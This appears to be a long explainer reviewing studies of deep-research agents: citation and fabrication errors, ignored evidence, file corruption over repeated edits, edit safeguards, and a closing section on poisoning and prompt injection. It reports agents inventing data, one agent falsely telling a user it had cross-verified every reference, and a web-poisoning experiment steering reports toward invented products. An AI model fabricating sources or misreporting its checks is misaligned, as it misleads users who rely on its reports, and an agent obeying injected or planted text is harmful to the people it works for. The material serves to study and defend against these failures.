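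The checker was right on 95.2% of Wikipedia claims and 87.3% of science claims in two public collections with known labels. Two annotators went through 20 complete runs, which averaged about 155 actions and 286 claims each. The team rewrote the prompts after each round, and the share of units with discrepancies fell from 71% to 46% and then to 4%. The rounds seem to have used the same 20 runs, in which case the rate for new runs is probably higher than 4%.

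### Four types of error

Zhan and colleagues look for errors in how an agent summarises and in how it plans:

- **Grounding errors.** In a fabrication, nothing the agent retrieved supports the claim. For example, the report might describe a payroll supplier as having raised its prices every year when no document mentions this. In a misattribution, the cited source does not support the claim but another retrieved source does. The report might correctly give 90 days' notice for freight and cite clause 14.2, which gives 30, instead of Schedule 4.
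- **Noise-induced errors.** The agent retrieves important evidence but writes from less relevant material. It might find Schedule 4 and then base the freight section on a general guide to shipping terms.
- **Intent errors.** The plan departs from the request. The agent might research the carrier's share price, or forget that the manager asked only about contracts renewing in 2027.
- **Propagation errors.** An action is reasonable in itself but relies on an earlier false claim. After wrongly noting that the packaging supplier is bankrupt, the agent might plan a search for replacements.

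The rate of grounding errors is:

grounding error rate = (fabricated claims + misattributed claims) / all claims

Suppose the notes and report on the six contracts contain 40 claims, of which 5 are fabrications and 4 are misattributions. The rate is (5 + 4)/40, or 22.5%. Correcting the four wrong citations would reduce it to 12.5% without changing any of the claims.

A grounding error can be a true statement that the model wrote from memory without having retrieved a source for it. Claims that are grounded can also be wrong, as the first freight paragraph was.

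To measure ignored evidence, software groups the retrieved chunks into clusters by meaning and ranks the clusters by relevance to the request. A cluster counts as used if at least one of its chunks supports a claim. Each ignored cluster has a penalty:

penalty = *S* × *N* / *R*

*S* is the number of chunks in the cluster, *R* is its rank, where 1 is the most relevant, and *N* is the number of lower-ranked clusters that the agent used. The noise score is the total penalty divided by an estimate of the worst possible total, in which the agent ignores the most relevant clusters and uses the rest.

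The measure gives little weight to evidence that appears only once. Suppose a search of the contracts produces four clusters. The most relevant one holds four clauses that give 30 days' notice, and the agent uses it. The second holds only Schedule 4, which changes the deadline. The agent ignores it but uses the third and fourth, for a penalty of 1 × 2/2 = 1. In the worst case, the agent would have ignored the top cluster, for a penalty of 4 × 3/1 = 12, so the score is 1/12, or about 8%. Lower scores are better, and this one is below the average for every agent in the test, even though the agent missed the change to the deadline.

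### The results for six agents

All scores in the table are on a scale of 0 to 100, where lower is better. "Faulty actions" are irrelevant, repeat earlier work or rely on a false claim. "Neglected conditions" are the parts of the request that no action addressed. xAI's agent, Grok, does not show its intermediate steps, so its planning has no score.

| Agent | Grounding errors | Ignored evidence | Faulty actions | Neglected conditions | Average |
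|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini) | 21.7 | 27.9 | 1.7 | 18.7 | 17.5 |
| OpenAI | 22.1 | 31.2 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 15.5 |
| Perplexity | 22.2 | 39.4 | 3.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 23.1 | 23.7 | 2.0 | 10.7 | 14.9 |
| xAI (Grok) | 27.4 | 48.2 | – | – | – |
| Salesforce | 32.3 | 10.0 | 2.9 | 28.8 | 18.5 |

Between 22% and 32% of claims had grounding errors. The four best agents are within 1.4 points of each other, too close to rank given how often the checker is wrong. The overall average isn't much use either, because it weights a neglected condition and a redundant search about equally. Salesforce's agent ignored the least evidence, probably because it retrieved a narrower set of documents.

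Agents with similar rates of grounding error can make different kinds of error. About 15% of the claims by OpenAI's agent were fabrications, and most of its other grounding errors were misattributions. Salesforce's agent misattributed more than 20% of its claims, which leaves at most 12% as fabrications. So it fabricated less often than OpenAI's agent, even though its grounding score was the worst. The purchasing manager can correct a misattribution by searching the contracts, but a fabrication may lead someone to look for a clause that does not exist.

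A citation can also point to a page that never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that Google's agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented 13.3% of the web addresses it cited, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%. Google's agent cited 113 addresses per question, of which about 15 were invented, while OpenAI's cited 41, of which one or two were invented. Some of OpenAI's other addresses also failed to open, mostly because the pages had moved or disappeared. The two agents have nearly the same grounding score in DeepHalluBench, so that score is a poor guide to how many dead links a reader will find.

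None of these are everyday error rates, because Zhan and colleagues kept only the 75 of 322 candidate questions from three existing benchmarks that provoked the most errors, then added 25 questions with no answer. In the February 2026 version of their paper, they say they chose the questions on which Google's agent did worst, which would put that agent at a disadvantage. In a later version, they say they used two open agents, gpt-researcher and MiroThinker, to choose them. Half of the questions ask for a short answer, and these led to more fabrication. Questions that asked for a report led to more misattribution, because reports have more citations.

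### Questions with no answer

The 25 unanswerable questions are ordinary puzzles with one detail changed. One is about a footballer who was the first from his country of birth to play in the English Premier League, with his star sign changed from Taurus to Scorpio so that nobody fits. The researchers spent about half an hour on each question to confirm that it had no answer. The correct response is to report that no answer exists.

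The table compares these unanswerable questions with 25 difficult questions that have answers. The middle column is each agent's total refusals minus its refusals on the unanswerable questions. Its figures may be off by up to three, because the team ran every question twice and counted an agent as correct if either run was correct.

| Agent | Answerable: correct | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused |
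|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 13 | 8 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| xAI | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Salesforce | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Google's agent answered every unanswerable question. Salesforce's agent refused 80% of them, but it also refused 80% of the answerable questions and got the other 20% wrong, so its refusals don't indicate whether a question can be answered. It still had the highest overall accuracy, 40%, although an agent that refused every question would score 50%.

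Zhan and colleagues say that OpenAI's and Perplexity's agents can distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. These counts don't support that for Perplexity's agent, which refused answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones. OpenAI's and Alibaba's agents refused unanswerable questions more often, but with 25 questions in each group, the differences could be chance.

Some unanswerable questions could look like a user's mistake. If a question gives the wrong star sign for the footballer it describes, a helpful researcher might name the footballer and point out the error. The danger is an answer that doesn't mention the error. If the manager asks for the fee for leaving the payroll contract early and the contract doesn't specify one, the useful reply is to say so. An agent that always supplies an answer would have to take a figure from elsewhere or make one up.

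### How far a false claim travels

False notes rarely affect later steps in Zhan and colleagues' scores, although they name this "domino effect" as one of the two main causes of failure. Even for Google's agent, which they single out as prone to it, only about 1.7% of planned actions relied on an earlier false claim, or two or three in a run of 155 actions.

Part of the explanation is that the 1.7% rate counts only actions, so it leaves out links between claims. To trace how errors spread, the team drew a dependency graph in which each point is an unsupported claim or a faulty action. An arrow runs from a claim to an action that relies on it. An arrow also runs from one claim to another if a model judges with high confidence that the later claim follows from the earlier one.

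Suppose the agent writes in its notes, without checking, that the freight contract has no schedules. It then plans to compare the contract's 30-day notice period with those of the other five contracts. The report later states that clause 14.2 alone governs notice and that nothing in the freight file amends it. In the graph, the note has three descendants, which are the planned comparison and the report's two claims. The comparison raises the action rate by one action in 155, or 0.6 percentage points.

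The most damaging effect is that the agent no longer plans to look for Schedule 4. Neither measure captures this, because an action the agent never planned cannot appear in the graph or in the count of actions.

The graph also has weaknesses as evidence of a domino effect. One claim can follow from another without being caused by it, for instance if the agent misreads the same page twice. Only Google's, OpenAI's and Salesforce's agents showed enough of their work for the team to draw a graph.

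For Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to others came in the first third of the run. This sounds like a special weakness at the start, but the first error in a chain always comes before the rest. If two linked errors fell at random points in a run, the earlier one would be in the first third 5/9 of the time, or 56%. For chains of three the figure would be 70%. So 57% is about what chance would produce and gives no reason to check early notes more carefully than later ones. (A false early note can still do more damage, because more steps follow it.)

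A separate analysis gives a better reason to check the notes, because it leaves out mistakes that the agent later noticed or abandoned. For the questions with short answers, a model read each trajectory and looked for the earliest error that led to the wrong final answer. For most agents, the most common such error was a fabricated claim in the intermediate notes. This result depends on the model's judgement of what caused the wrong answer.

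*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) planted 346 false claims at the start of a four-stage chain of language models and tested after each stage whether checking tools could still detect them. At the first stage, at least one tool detected every claim. About 70% stayed detectable throughout, but at least 23% had become undetectable by the end. Some 11% became undetectable at the first hand-over and stayed that way. Natural errors may behave differently from planted ones, but the experiment suggests that a checker who sees only the final report is at a disadvantage, even with good tools. The purchasing manager would have a better chance of catching "no schedules" in the notes, where it is a short, specific statement, than in a paragraph that only calls clause 14.2 the governing term.

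### Early evidence and repeated evidence

An agent can also go wrong by using only some of the accurate evidence in its context. Zhan and colleagues found two patterns in what agents leave out.

The first is a preference for early evidence. Agents used far fewer chunks in the later part of a run. They also ignored the most relevant material in the last third, even though their searches were returning better documents by then. Some of this is harmless, since an agent doesn't need a late page that confirms what it has already written. The preference may be fairly mild. In Salesforce's agent, about 39% of the evidence used came from the early stage, compared with the 33% expected if use had been even.

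The second is a preference for repeated evidence. The clusters that agents used were larger than those they ignored. For Google's agent, the averages were 4.0 and 2.5 chunks. But a cluster counts as used if the agent draws on any one of its chunks, so a larger cluster has more chances to be counted. An agent that used each chunk with a probability of 30%, regardless of repetition, would use 30% of single chunks and 76% of clusters of four (1 − 0.7⁴). The team repeated the comparison among clusters of nearly equal relevance, and all six agents still ignored small ones more often. This rules out the possibility that small clusters were simply less relevant, but larger clusters still had more chances to be counted, so it is uncertain how strongly agents favour repetition.

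The two preferences would affect a report on six contracts differently. Suppose five of the contracts require 30 days' notice and the freight contract requires 90 because of Schedule 4.

If the agent favors evidence it reads early, the result depends on the order in which it reads the files. If it opens the freight file first, the report will probably include the 90 days. If it opens that file last, it may already have written that all the contracts require 30 days, and may leave that sentence unchanged. The manager could test for this by running the request again with the files in reverse order.

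If the agent favors repeated evidence, changing the order would not help, because five clauses would still be similar and only Schedule 4 would differ. The agent would probably describe 30 days as the usual term and omit the exception, which the manager most needs to know. Asking for a table with a row and clause number for each contract should help with both problems, because the agent then has to fill in the freight row even if it differs from the others.

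### DEFT and its fourteen failures

The grounding score has no category for reports that are shallow or badly organised. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers these failures in a classification called DEFT. The team, from the Chinese phone maker OPPO, collected about 1,000 reports by agents available in 2025, on tasks adapted from DeepResearch Bench. It used five language models from different companies to name the failures in them. The team merged similar names until 51 remained, and human experts reduced these to 14 types in three rounds. The team had set aside 36 other reports, from two agents, and found no new types in them.

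Of all the failures, 28% concerned reasoning, 33% retrieval and 39% the writing. The most common types were:

| Failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Inventing plausible methods, data or cases | 18.95% |
| Gathering too little outside information | 16.30% |
| Shallow analysis | 11.09% |
| Departing from the required style or format | 10.73% |
| Misunderstanding the request | 10.55% |
| Failing to verify sources or cross-check data | 8.72% |

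These percentages are shares of failures, not of reports, so the proportion of reports containing inventions may not be 19%. In one essay on famous investors, the model Kimi K2 wrote that a private family fund had an audited return of 30.2% a year, although such figures are not generally public. In a review of research on AI counselling, an agent told the user it had cross-verified every reference, but several links were dead and some of the papers were of a kind the user had told it to exclude.

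The tasks encouraged agents to invent material. One required interviews with five to eight industry experts, which none of these agents could carry out. Another, given to Perplexity's agent, required a statistical survey of 20 years of corrosion research, using databases the agent could not open. The agent still filled all 11 chapters it had planned. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues call this rigid planning, because the agent kept to its plan after discovering that it could not carry it out. The plan suited the request, so it would have passed a test that checks only for irrelevant or redundant actions.

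An agent can also cite a source in one part of a report but not use it in another part where it is relevant. Google's agent had to estimate how often Chinese metro trains replace their carbon contact strips, which collect current from the overhead line. It took the rate from a 2017 report on high-speed trains, even though it had found a 2023 paper about worn strips on a metro line and cited it elsewhere in the report.

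### Contradictions and drift

Yu and colleagues separate errors in using tools, which they call system-level, from errors in carrying out the task. Tool errors were frequent but often did little harm. On GAIA, a set of multi-step questions, the open model MiroThinker-30B made an error in 72% of its steps and still answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, a harder set, it made errors in only 25% of its steps but answered 17% correctly. Agents can recover from a bad tool call because the harness usually returns an error message or an empty result, but they get no such signal when they write an unsupported sentence.

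For agents that write reports, the task-level scheme has three types of failure. In synthesis hallucination, the agent writes content with little support in the sources, often to fill a gap in the required structure. In contradiction neglect, it fails to reconcile sources that disagree, usually relying on whichever came early or was most prominent. In goal drift, it gradually loses track of the user's instructions as the context fills up. A GPT-5 judge checked 100 reports from each of two agents for these failures. The agents were LangChain's Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, and Step Deep Research, running on Step-3.5-Flash.

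| Reports with | Open Deep Research | Step Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| None of these errors | 44 | 13 |
| Contradiction neglect | 10 | 23 |
| Synthesis hallucination | 25 | 80 |
| Goal drift | 51 | 7 |

A report can have several errors, so the columns add up to more than 100. The judge and the first agent use the same model, which may have helped that agent. Still, the difference between 25 and 80 is large. Open Deep Research tended to forget instructions, while Step Deep Research followed them and filled the gaps with unsupported material.

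Contradiction neglect rarely occurred alone. All ten Open Deep Research reports with this error also had another, as did 20 of the 23 from Step Deep Research. An agent that misses a disagreement between sources may also miss that a claim has no source.

In one example, the user asked whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year can have a measurable effect on its region. For an airport in Rapid City, a search result gave direct spending of $295 million. The report gave $153 million and did not mention the higher figure. It then estimated jobs from the number of seats on departing flights, using rates of 0.0114 and 0.005 jobs per seat. For 500,000 seats, these rates give 5,700 and 2,500 jobs, but the report gave 1,560. For several of its precise figures, the report cited documents that the agent had been unable to open.

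General quality scores did not reflect much of the unsupported content. Step Deep Research averaged 48.0 on DeepResearch Bench, close to the reference reports' 50, but the GPT-5 judge found unsupported content in 80% of its reports.

### Where the three classifications agree

The three schemes use different names for many of the same failures. The table matches them by their definitions.

| What goes wrong | DeepHalluBench | DEFT | Yu and colleagues |
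|---|---|---|---|
| A claim has no support | Fabrication | Strategic content fabrication | Synthesis hallucination |
| The cited source is the wrong one | Misattribution | No separate type | No separate type |
| The agent ignores evidence it has found | Noise-induced error | Information handling deficiency | Observation neglect |
| Sources disagree | No separate type | Verification or integration failure | Contradiction neglect |
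| The agent ignores part of the request | Intent error | Misunderstanding the request | Goal drift |
| The agent searches too little | Not counted | Insufficient information | Premature stopping |

All three studies find that agents often write things their sources do not support. Their percentages are not directly comparable, because Zhan and colleagues count claims, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues count failures, and Yu and colleagues count reports. Planned actions were mostly sensible in DeepHalluBench, and fewer failures fell under reasoning than under retrieval or writing in DEFT. Together, the studies suggest that most problems arise after the agent has decided what to do, when it has to gather enough evidence and use it accurately.

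DeepHalluBench has no category for contradictions, which matters for the contracts. A sentence that gives the notice period as 30 days and cites clause 14.2 counts as grounded, even if the agent has also retrieved Schedule 4. The omission might affect the noise score, but only slightly. Under the scheme of Yu and colleagues, the same sentence clearly counts as contradiction neglect.

The agents in all three studies ran on models from early 2026 or before, so the figures may be too high for the agents on sale now. Basic tool handling has clearly improved. In the runs that Yu and colleagues examined, MiroThinker wrote a tool call that the program could not parse in only 46 of about 19,600 steps. Most of its other tool errors came from poor choices, such as searching Wikipedia for a research paper that is not there, or from websites that block automated readers.

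How agents select evidence shows less sign of improvement. Zhan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the much stronger GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent and ran both versions on 20 questions. The share of evidence from the early stage barely changed, from 38.9% to 39.4%. The correlation between how varied the evidence was and how much of it the agent ignored also barely changed, from 0.515 to 0.496. They conclude that these patterns come from how the agent organises its work, not from the model. Twenty questions on one agent are weak support for that conclusion, and in the later version of their paper the correlation is statistically significant for only three of the six agents.

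The results of the replacement test also don't show whether GPT-5 fabricated or misattributed fewer claims. Alibaba's experiments with WebWeaver suggest that a stronger model can greatly reduce such errors.

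## A test of what happens to a user's files under repeated editing

An agent can read its sources correctly and still damage the files it edits. Suppose the purchasing manager keeps a register of the six contracts, a text file with each supplier's dates, prices and notice period. Over several months, an agent sorts it by date, splits it by department, converts the prices to euros and merges it again. It may rewrite the whole file each time. If "90 days" turns into "30 days" on the fourth rewrite, every later report that uses the register will give the wrong freight deadline, even though it cites the register correctly.

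In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much models damage files over repeated edits. They built a test called DELEGATE-52 from real files in 52 lines of work, including accounting, genealogy, crystallography and music notation, and put 19 models through chains of 20 edits. By the end, the three best models then available had corrupted an average of 25% of the content.

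### Measuring damage by undoing each edit

Nobody could check thousands of edited files by hand, and there is no correct version of each one to compare it with. The team avoided both problems by pairing every instruction with a second one that reverses it:

1. The model receives a file and a forward instruction. For example, it has to split the accounts of a non-profit, Hack Club, into one file for each category of expense.
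2. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it receives those files and the backward instruction, which is to merge them into one file in date order.
3. A program compares the result with the original. A perfect model would have restored it exactly.
4. The next pair of instructions starts from the result, including any damage.

Ten pairs make 20 interactions. The context also contains 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that aren't needed for the task, such as Hack Club's reimbursement policy.

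A word-by-word comparison would penalise harmless changes, so the team wrote a separate program for each of the 52 domains. It breaks a file into its parts and scores how well they match:

*RS*@*k* = sim(*s*, *ŝ*)

Here *s* is the original file, *ŝ* is the file after *k* interactions, and sim is a similarity between 0 and 1. For a recipe, the ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score, and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. A score of 75% therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of the words survived.

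The team scored the files with a program, although an LLM judge would have been simpler to set up. When they had GPT-5.4 rate the harder cases, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the program's scores. LLM judges tended to overrate files that looked right but contained serious errors.

The measure can understate damage. In about one step in six, the model carried out only part of the instruction, which left it less to undo. The comparison programs also miss any detail they were not written to check.

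Other features make the test harsher than ordinary work. Nobody looks at the file between edits, and the team chose edits that restructure a document and left out jobs a short program could do. A formatting slip can lower the score more than it would bother a human reader, although the team adjusted its programs to tolerate common slips. The score measures only whether content survives. Laban told IT Brew that the errors "do not reflect business outcomes or user satisfaction".

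### The spread across models and domains

The table gives the average score, in per cent, for seven of the 19 models.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |
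| GPT-5 Nano | 30.3 | 11.4 | 10.0 |

The 25% figure is the average loss for the top three models, and the average across all 19 was 50%. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions but were 16 points apart after 20, so a short trial is a poor way to choose a model for a long job.

Python was the main exception. In that domain, 17 of the 19 models preserved at least 98% of the content, the score Laban and colleagues treat as the threshold for delegating work safely. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, reached that threshold in only 11 of the 52 domains. The final score was 80% or lower in about 80% of the combinations of model and domain.

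Models did better on repetitive, structured files than on ordinary prose. Splitting, merging and classifying tended to do more damage than local edits, though these associations were weak and came from GPT-5.2 alone. The manager's register is probably safer than the report, which is mostly prose.

### Longer files, longer chains and irrelevant documents

To isolate the effect of length, the team cut files from five domains to six sizes and gave them to GPT-5.4. After two interactions, the model had preserved 97.3% of the content of the smallest files (about 1,000 tokens) and 90.1% of the largest (about 10,000 tokens). After 20 interactions, it had preserved 91.4% and 59.9%, so the gap between the smallest and largest files had grown from 7.2 to 31.5 percentage points. Many reports are well over 10,000 tokens, which is beyond the range of this test.

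Damage kept accumulating in longer chains, and GPT-5.4's score had fallen to 58.7% after 100 interactions, with no sign of levelling off. Irrelevant files also did more harm as the chain went on. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.4 points after two interactions but by 6.3 points after 20. Users can easily reduce this harm by giving the agent only the files it needs.

In a small trial with photographs, the best image model scored 30% after 20 edits. An agent that needs to change a chart should redraw it from the data instead of editing the image.

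### The dispute over tools

The team gave four GPT models tools to read, write and delete files and to run Python. All four did worse than without tools, by about 6 points on average and by 3.2 for GPT-5.4. They read two to five times as much text with the tools, and often still wrote out whole files, although a program can change one line and leave the rest alone. GPT-5.4 relied on code alone for only 45% of its edits.

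In a Hacker News discussion, *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the software developer Simon Willison objected that the harness had no command for replacing a passage in place. He argued that reading a file and writing it out again is the same risky procedure with an extra step. Laban and colleagues had described the harness as basic, and Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* adds that it does not represent production systems built for particular work.

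It is less clear whether such a command would have changed the scores. In the same Hacker News discussion, a developer of coding agents doubted that search-and-replace is more accurate than a full rewrite, and another user reported that Claude Code loses comments when it moves part of a function to another file. *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026) found the two methods about equally good at changing code. *SWE-Edit* (2026) describes search-and-replace as efficient for local changes, but says a stray space can easily make it fail. Rewriting the whole file works better for restructuring but is error-prone in long files.

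Most DELEGATE-52 edits restructure the document, and replacing single passages should help least with those. Willison's objection is stronger for small edits, such as correcting one deadline in a long report. A good editing tool might make that correction with almost no risk to the other pages, and the 25% figure can't be used to estimate that risk. The study also had no human editors for comparison.

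### How small losses compound

If every edit destroyed the same fraction *r* of what was left, the file would retain (1 − *r*)²⁰ of its content after 20 edits. For a loss of 25%:

*r* = 1 − 0.75^(1/20) ≈ 0.0143

That is about 1.4% per edit. Many users would happily accept an assistant that preserved 98.6% of a file each time.

The top three models lost content faster in early edits than in later ones. At a constant loss of 1.4% per edit, they would have had 97% left after two edits and 87% after ten, but they averaged 95% and 82%. In the long chains, GPT-5.4 had 72.9% left after 20 edits and 58.7% after 100. If it had kept losing content at the rate of the first 20 edits, it would have had 21% left after 100.

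Repetition may explain part of the slowdown, because the long chains reuse the same few edits. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 finished with 87.1% when it repeated a single pair of instructions and 66.9% when the pairs varied. A manager who asks for something different each month is closer to the varied case.

Single files also declined unevenly. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure. These failures accounted for 81% to 86% of the top three models' losses. After 20 interactions, at least one had occurred in 38% of Gemini's runs, 50% of Claude Opus's and 55% of GPT-5.4's. The affected runs lost about 50 points each to these failures, not counting any later recovery.

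Suppose, as an invented example, that each edit has a 5% chance of destroying 28.6% of the file and otherwise does no harm. The expected loss is still 1.43% per edit, and the average file still has 75% left after 20 edits. But 36% of the files (0.95²⁰) are undamaged, while the others lose 39% on average.

### Why rare errors are hard to notice

Six edits without a critical failure were weak evidence that the rest of the run would be free of them. Among runs that eventually had a critical failure, the first came after the sixth edit in 57% of Gemini runs and 46% of Claude Opus runs. A manager who checked the register carefully after each of the first six edits, found nothing seriously wrong and stopped checking could therefore miss a later failure.

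The same problem arises inside a file. If an agent has made small errors in 20 of 100 entries, a reader who checks ten at random has a 90% chance of finding at least one. If it has made only one error, but a disastrous one, the same check has a 10% chance of finding it. Many small errors also make a reader wary, while one wrong notice period among 99 correct entries does not.

The better models also made errors that are harder to see. Most of the damage by GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano (70% to 73%) was missing content, which is easier to notice because the file gets shorter. Missing content explained only 22% to 27% of the damage by the two Claude models. Most of their damage was content that was still in the file but wrong.

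### Tests of newer systems

There seem to be no published DELEGATE-52 scores for models released since the study. The 25% figure is probably too high for the best models of late 2026, because scores had been rising fast. GPT-4o scored 14.7%, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%.

Other tests suggest that newer agents still change things they should leave alone. In *The Last Mile Is the File*, Wu and Wu (2026) gave three commercial agents 170 editing tasks in spreadsheets, slides and documents. One of the agents was OpenAI's Codex, labelled as running GPT-6 Sol. On the 50 easy tasks, Codex made every requested change, but in eight workbooks it also made a hidden worksheet visible. On the 50 hard tasks, which involve several linked files, it delivered valid files 49 times but never met all of a task's requirements. Much of that failure came from incomplete updates rather than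 damage. The automatic checks are strict, and no person judged whether the files were usable.

One of their cases closely resembles the freight contract. WorkBuddy, another of the three agents, had to change a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance. It changed the deadline correctly but dropped the condition that the invoice must comply with the rules.

A more explicit prompt can reduce unwanted changes. In the code-editing tests of *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), it cut GPT-5.5's excess changes by nearly half and Claude Opus 4.7's by about a fifth, without making either model less accurate. Both models still made some excess changes.

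### Notes, tables and drafts in a report-writing agent

Report-writing agents differ in how often they rewrite finished text. Google's test-time diffusion agent, which rewrites its whole draft in every round, comes closest to the procedure in DELEGATE-52, while AgentCPM-Report and WebWeaver leave finished sections alone. The break rates reported earlier came from only a few revisions of each report, but in a long project an agent may rewrite the same notes and tables many more times.

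Rewriting is especially risky when the model can no longer see the source. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, the improved global editor sees at most 24,000 characters of source excerpts, and no more than 2,400 from any one source. Such an editor would have to rely on the draft alone for most claims in a report as long as LongCat's 121,000-character one on the labour market.

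It is safer to have a program copy the wording of Schedule 4 into the notes once, without passing it through a model, and compare every later version with that copy. Comparing each draft only with the previous one is not enough, because if the fourth version of the register changed 90 days to 30, the fifth and sixth will match it. The agent can rebuild a damaged table from the contracts only if the contracts are intact.

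### Read-only originals and version comparison

The harness can protect the contracts by giving the agent read-only access to them. The agent then edits copies, so it can damage only those. Ordinary software enforces these permissions, whether or not the model follows its instructions.

The drafts need a different safeguard, because the agent has to change them. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests one that limits every edit. A model uses the user's request to specify which files the agent may change, how many lines it may change and which passages it must keep word for word. For a request to change a paper's title, the reference limits allow two changed lines in one file and protect the author's name and two section labels. Ordinary code checks a preview of the edit and saves exactly that preview, provided the files have not changed in the meantime.

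The team tested this on 30 tasks in LaTeX, a typesetting format, with three fairly small models. They planted faults to see which methods would save them to the file.

| Method | Successful edits | Planted faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Changing a passage, no limits | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Changing a passage, tied to the file's current content | 57 of 180 | 120 |
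| Limits written by one model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Limits reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 | 0 |

The results strongly favour the limits, but the faults tested were the kinds that the limits were designed to stop. The limits would not stop an agent from writing the wrong deadline on a line it was allowed to change. The second model's review did not raise the success rate.

Chen, Yu and colleagues also tried Git, the program that software developers use to record and merge versions of files. Git merged the agent's changes with other people's without a conflict in 176 of 180 cases, but the merged files included 123 planted faults. Git detects conflicting changes, but it cannot identify which changes the user wanted.

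Version comparison therefore protects a file only if a person or program examines the differences, and it works best when there are few of them. *Diffs vs. Whole Files* (2026) notes that human code reviewers also normally read changes as a list of local edits, but that models sometimes write edits the harness cannot apply. Tracked changes in a word processor give the purchasing manager much the same view, though there seems to be no published test of them with agents. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) proposes version history, undo and comparison views for chat records that a user can rewrite, but does not test them.

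A program can check some differences without a person. In *the hidden corruption tax of ai delegation*, Danjou recommends the automatic checks that software teams already run on every change a human colleague makes. After each edit to the register, such a check could confirm that it still lists six suppliers, that every date is valid and that each notice period matches the stored clause.

*WordInferBench* (2026) reports that agents that edit a Word document through its internal code can produce a file that Word cannot open, or one whose changes Word discards without warning. A harness should therefore also open the saved file and read the changed passage to confirm that the edit is there.

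Asking another model whether the file looks right is less dependable. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) found that a separate checker called Jev raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate on spreadsheet tasks from 60.0% to 66.4%, but lowered the much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol's from 87.9% to 81.1%. In one task, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly left some cells blank, then filled them with the word "Keep" after Jev rejected the file.

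## Source material that misleads the agent, and private material that leaks out

Read-only access stops the agent from changing the contracts, but the contracts can still mislead the agent. The errors described so far were accidental, such as a misread clause or a damaged table. Other errors are caused by people who want to change a report's conclusions or obtain a company's files. An agent can also reveal private material without anyone trying to make it do so.

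In poisoning, someone plants a false or promotional statement in a source, and the agent treats it as true. In prompt injection, a document contains text that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user. An agent can also leak private details by putting them into a web search.

All three could affect the freight section of the purchasing manager's report. A forum comment praising a carrier that does not exist would be poisoning. Text hidden in the carrier's PDF that makes the model rate the renewal as low-risk would be prompt injection. A search that names the company next to the price it pays for freight would be a leak, even if every document were genuine.

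### Why a model can mistake a document for an instruction

An operating system can mark a region of memory as data, which stops the processor from running anything stored there. A language model has no such barrier between commands and data. The harness puts the manager's request and the text of the contracts into the same context, and the model generates its output from all of it.

Developers can put markers around a document or add a warning that its contents are not commands. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these measures useful but says they do not create a hard security boundary. The warning is only more text, which the model usually follows but can ignore.

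Training a model to ignore every instruction in a document would not work either. Clause 14.2 of the freight contract refers the reader to Schedule 4, and the agent should read that schedule. The manager might also upload a template and want the agent to follow its directions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separating instructions from data as an open research problem, partly because the model would have to find the instructions in a document and decide which ones to follow.

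*SecPO* (2026) defines the problem more narrowly, assuming that the agent already knows which parts of its context to trust. An attack succeeds if the model completes the planted task. A good defence makes the model ignore planted tasks but keeps it about as useful as before when there is no attack. This definition excludes cases like the template, where the user wants the agent to follow some of the instructions in a file.

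Even a perfect barrier between instructions and data would stop only prompt injection. It would not stop a false statement about freight prices, because the agent would be right to read that statement as data. Nor would it stop the agent from leaking private material through a web search, which can happen without any planted text.

### A planted sentence on a page that anyone can edit

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech measured how easily a false statement on the web reaches a report. They gave 176 questions on 11 topics to STORM and two other agents with public code, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The topics included cancelling a cable service, choosing antivirus software and finding a restaurant.

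Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where the public writes the content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved one or more of these pages for several different questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions about products. Running many searches gives an agent only weak protection against a bad page if the searches keep returning that page.

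A program between the agent and the search engine added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the search result for one page per topic, and only when the agent's own search had returned that page. The team did not alter any real website.

| Share of runs | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered text reached the agent | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
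| Report named the invented product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
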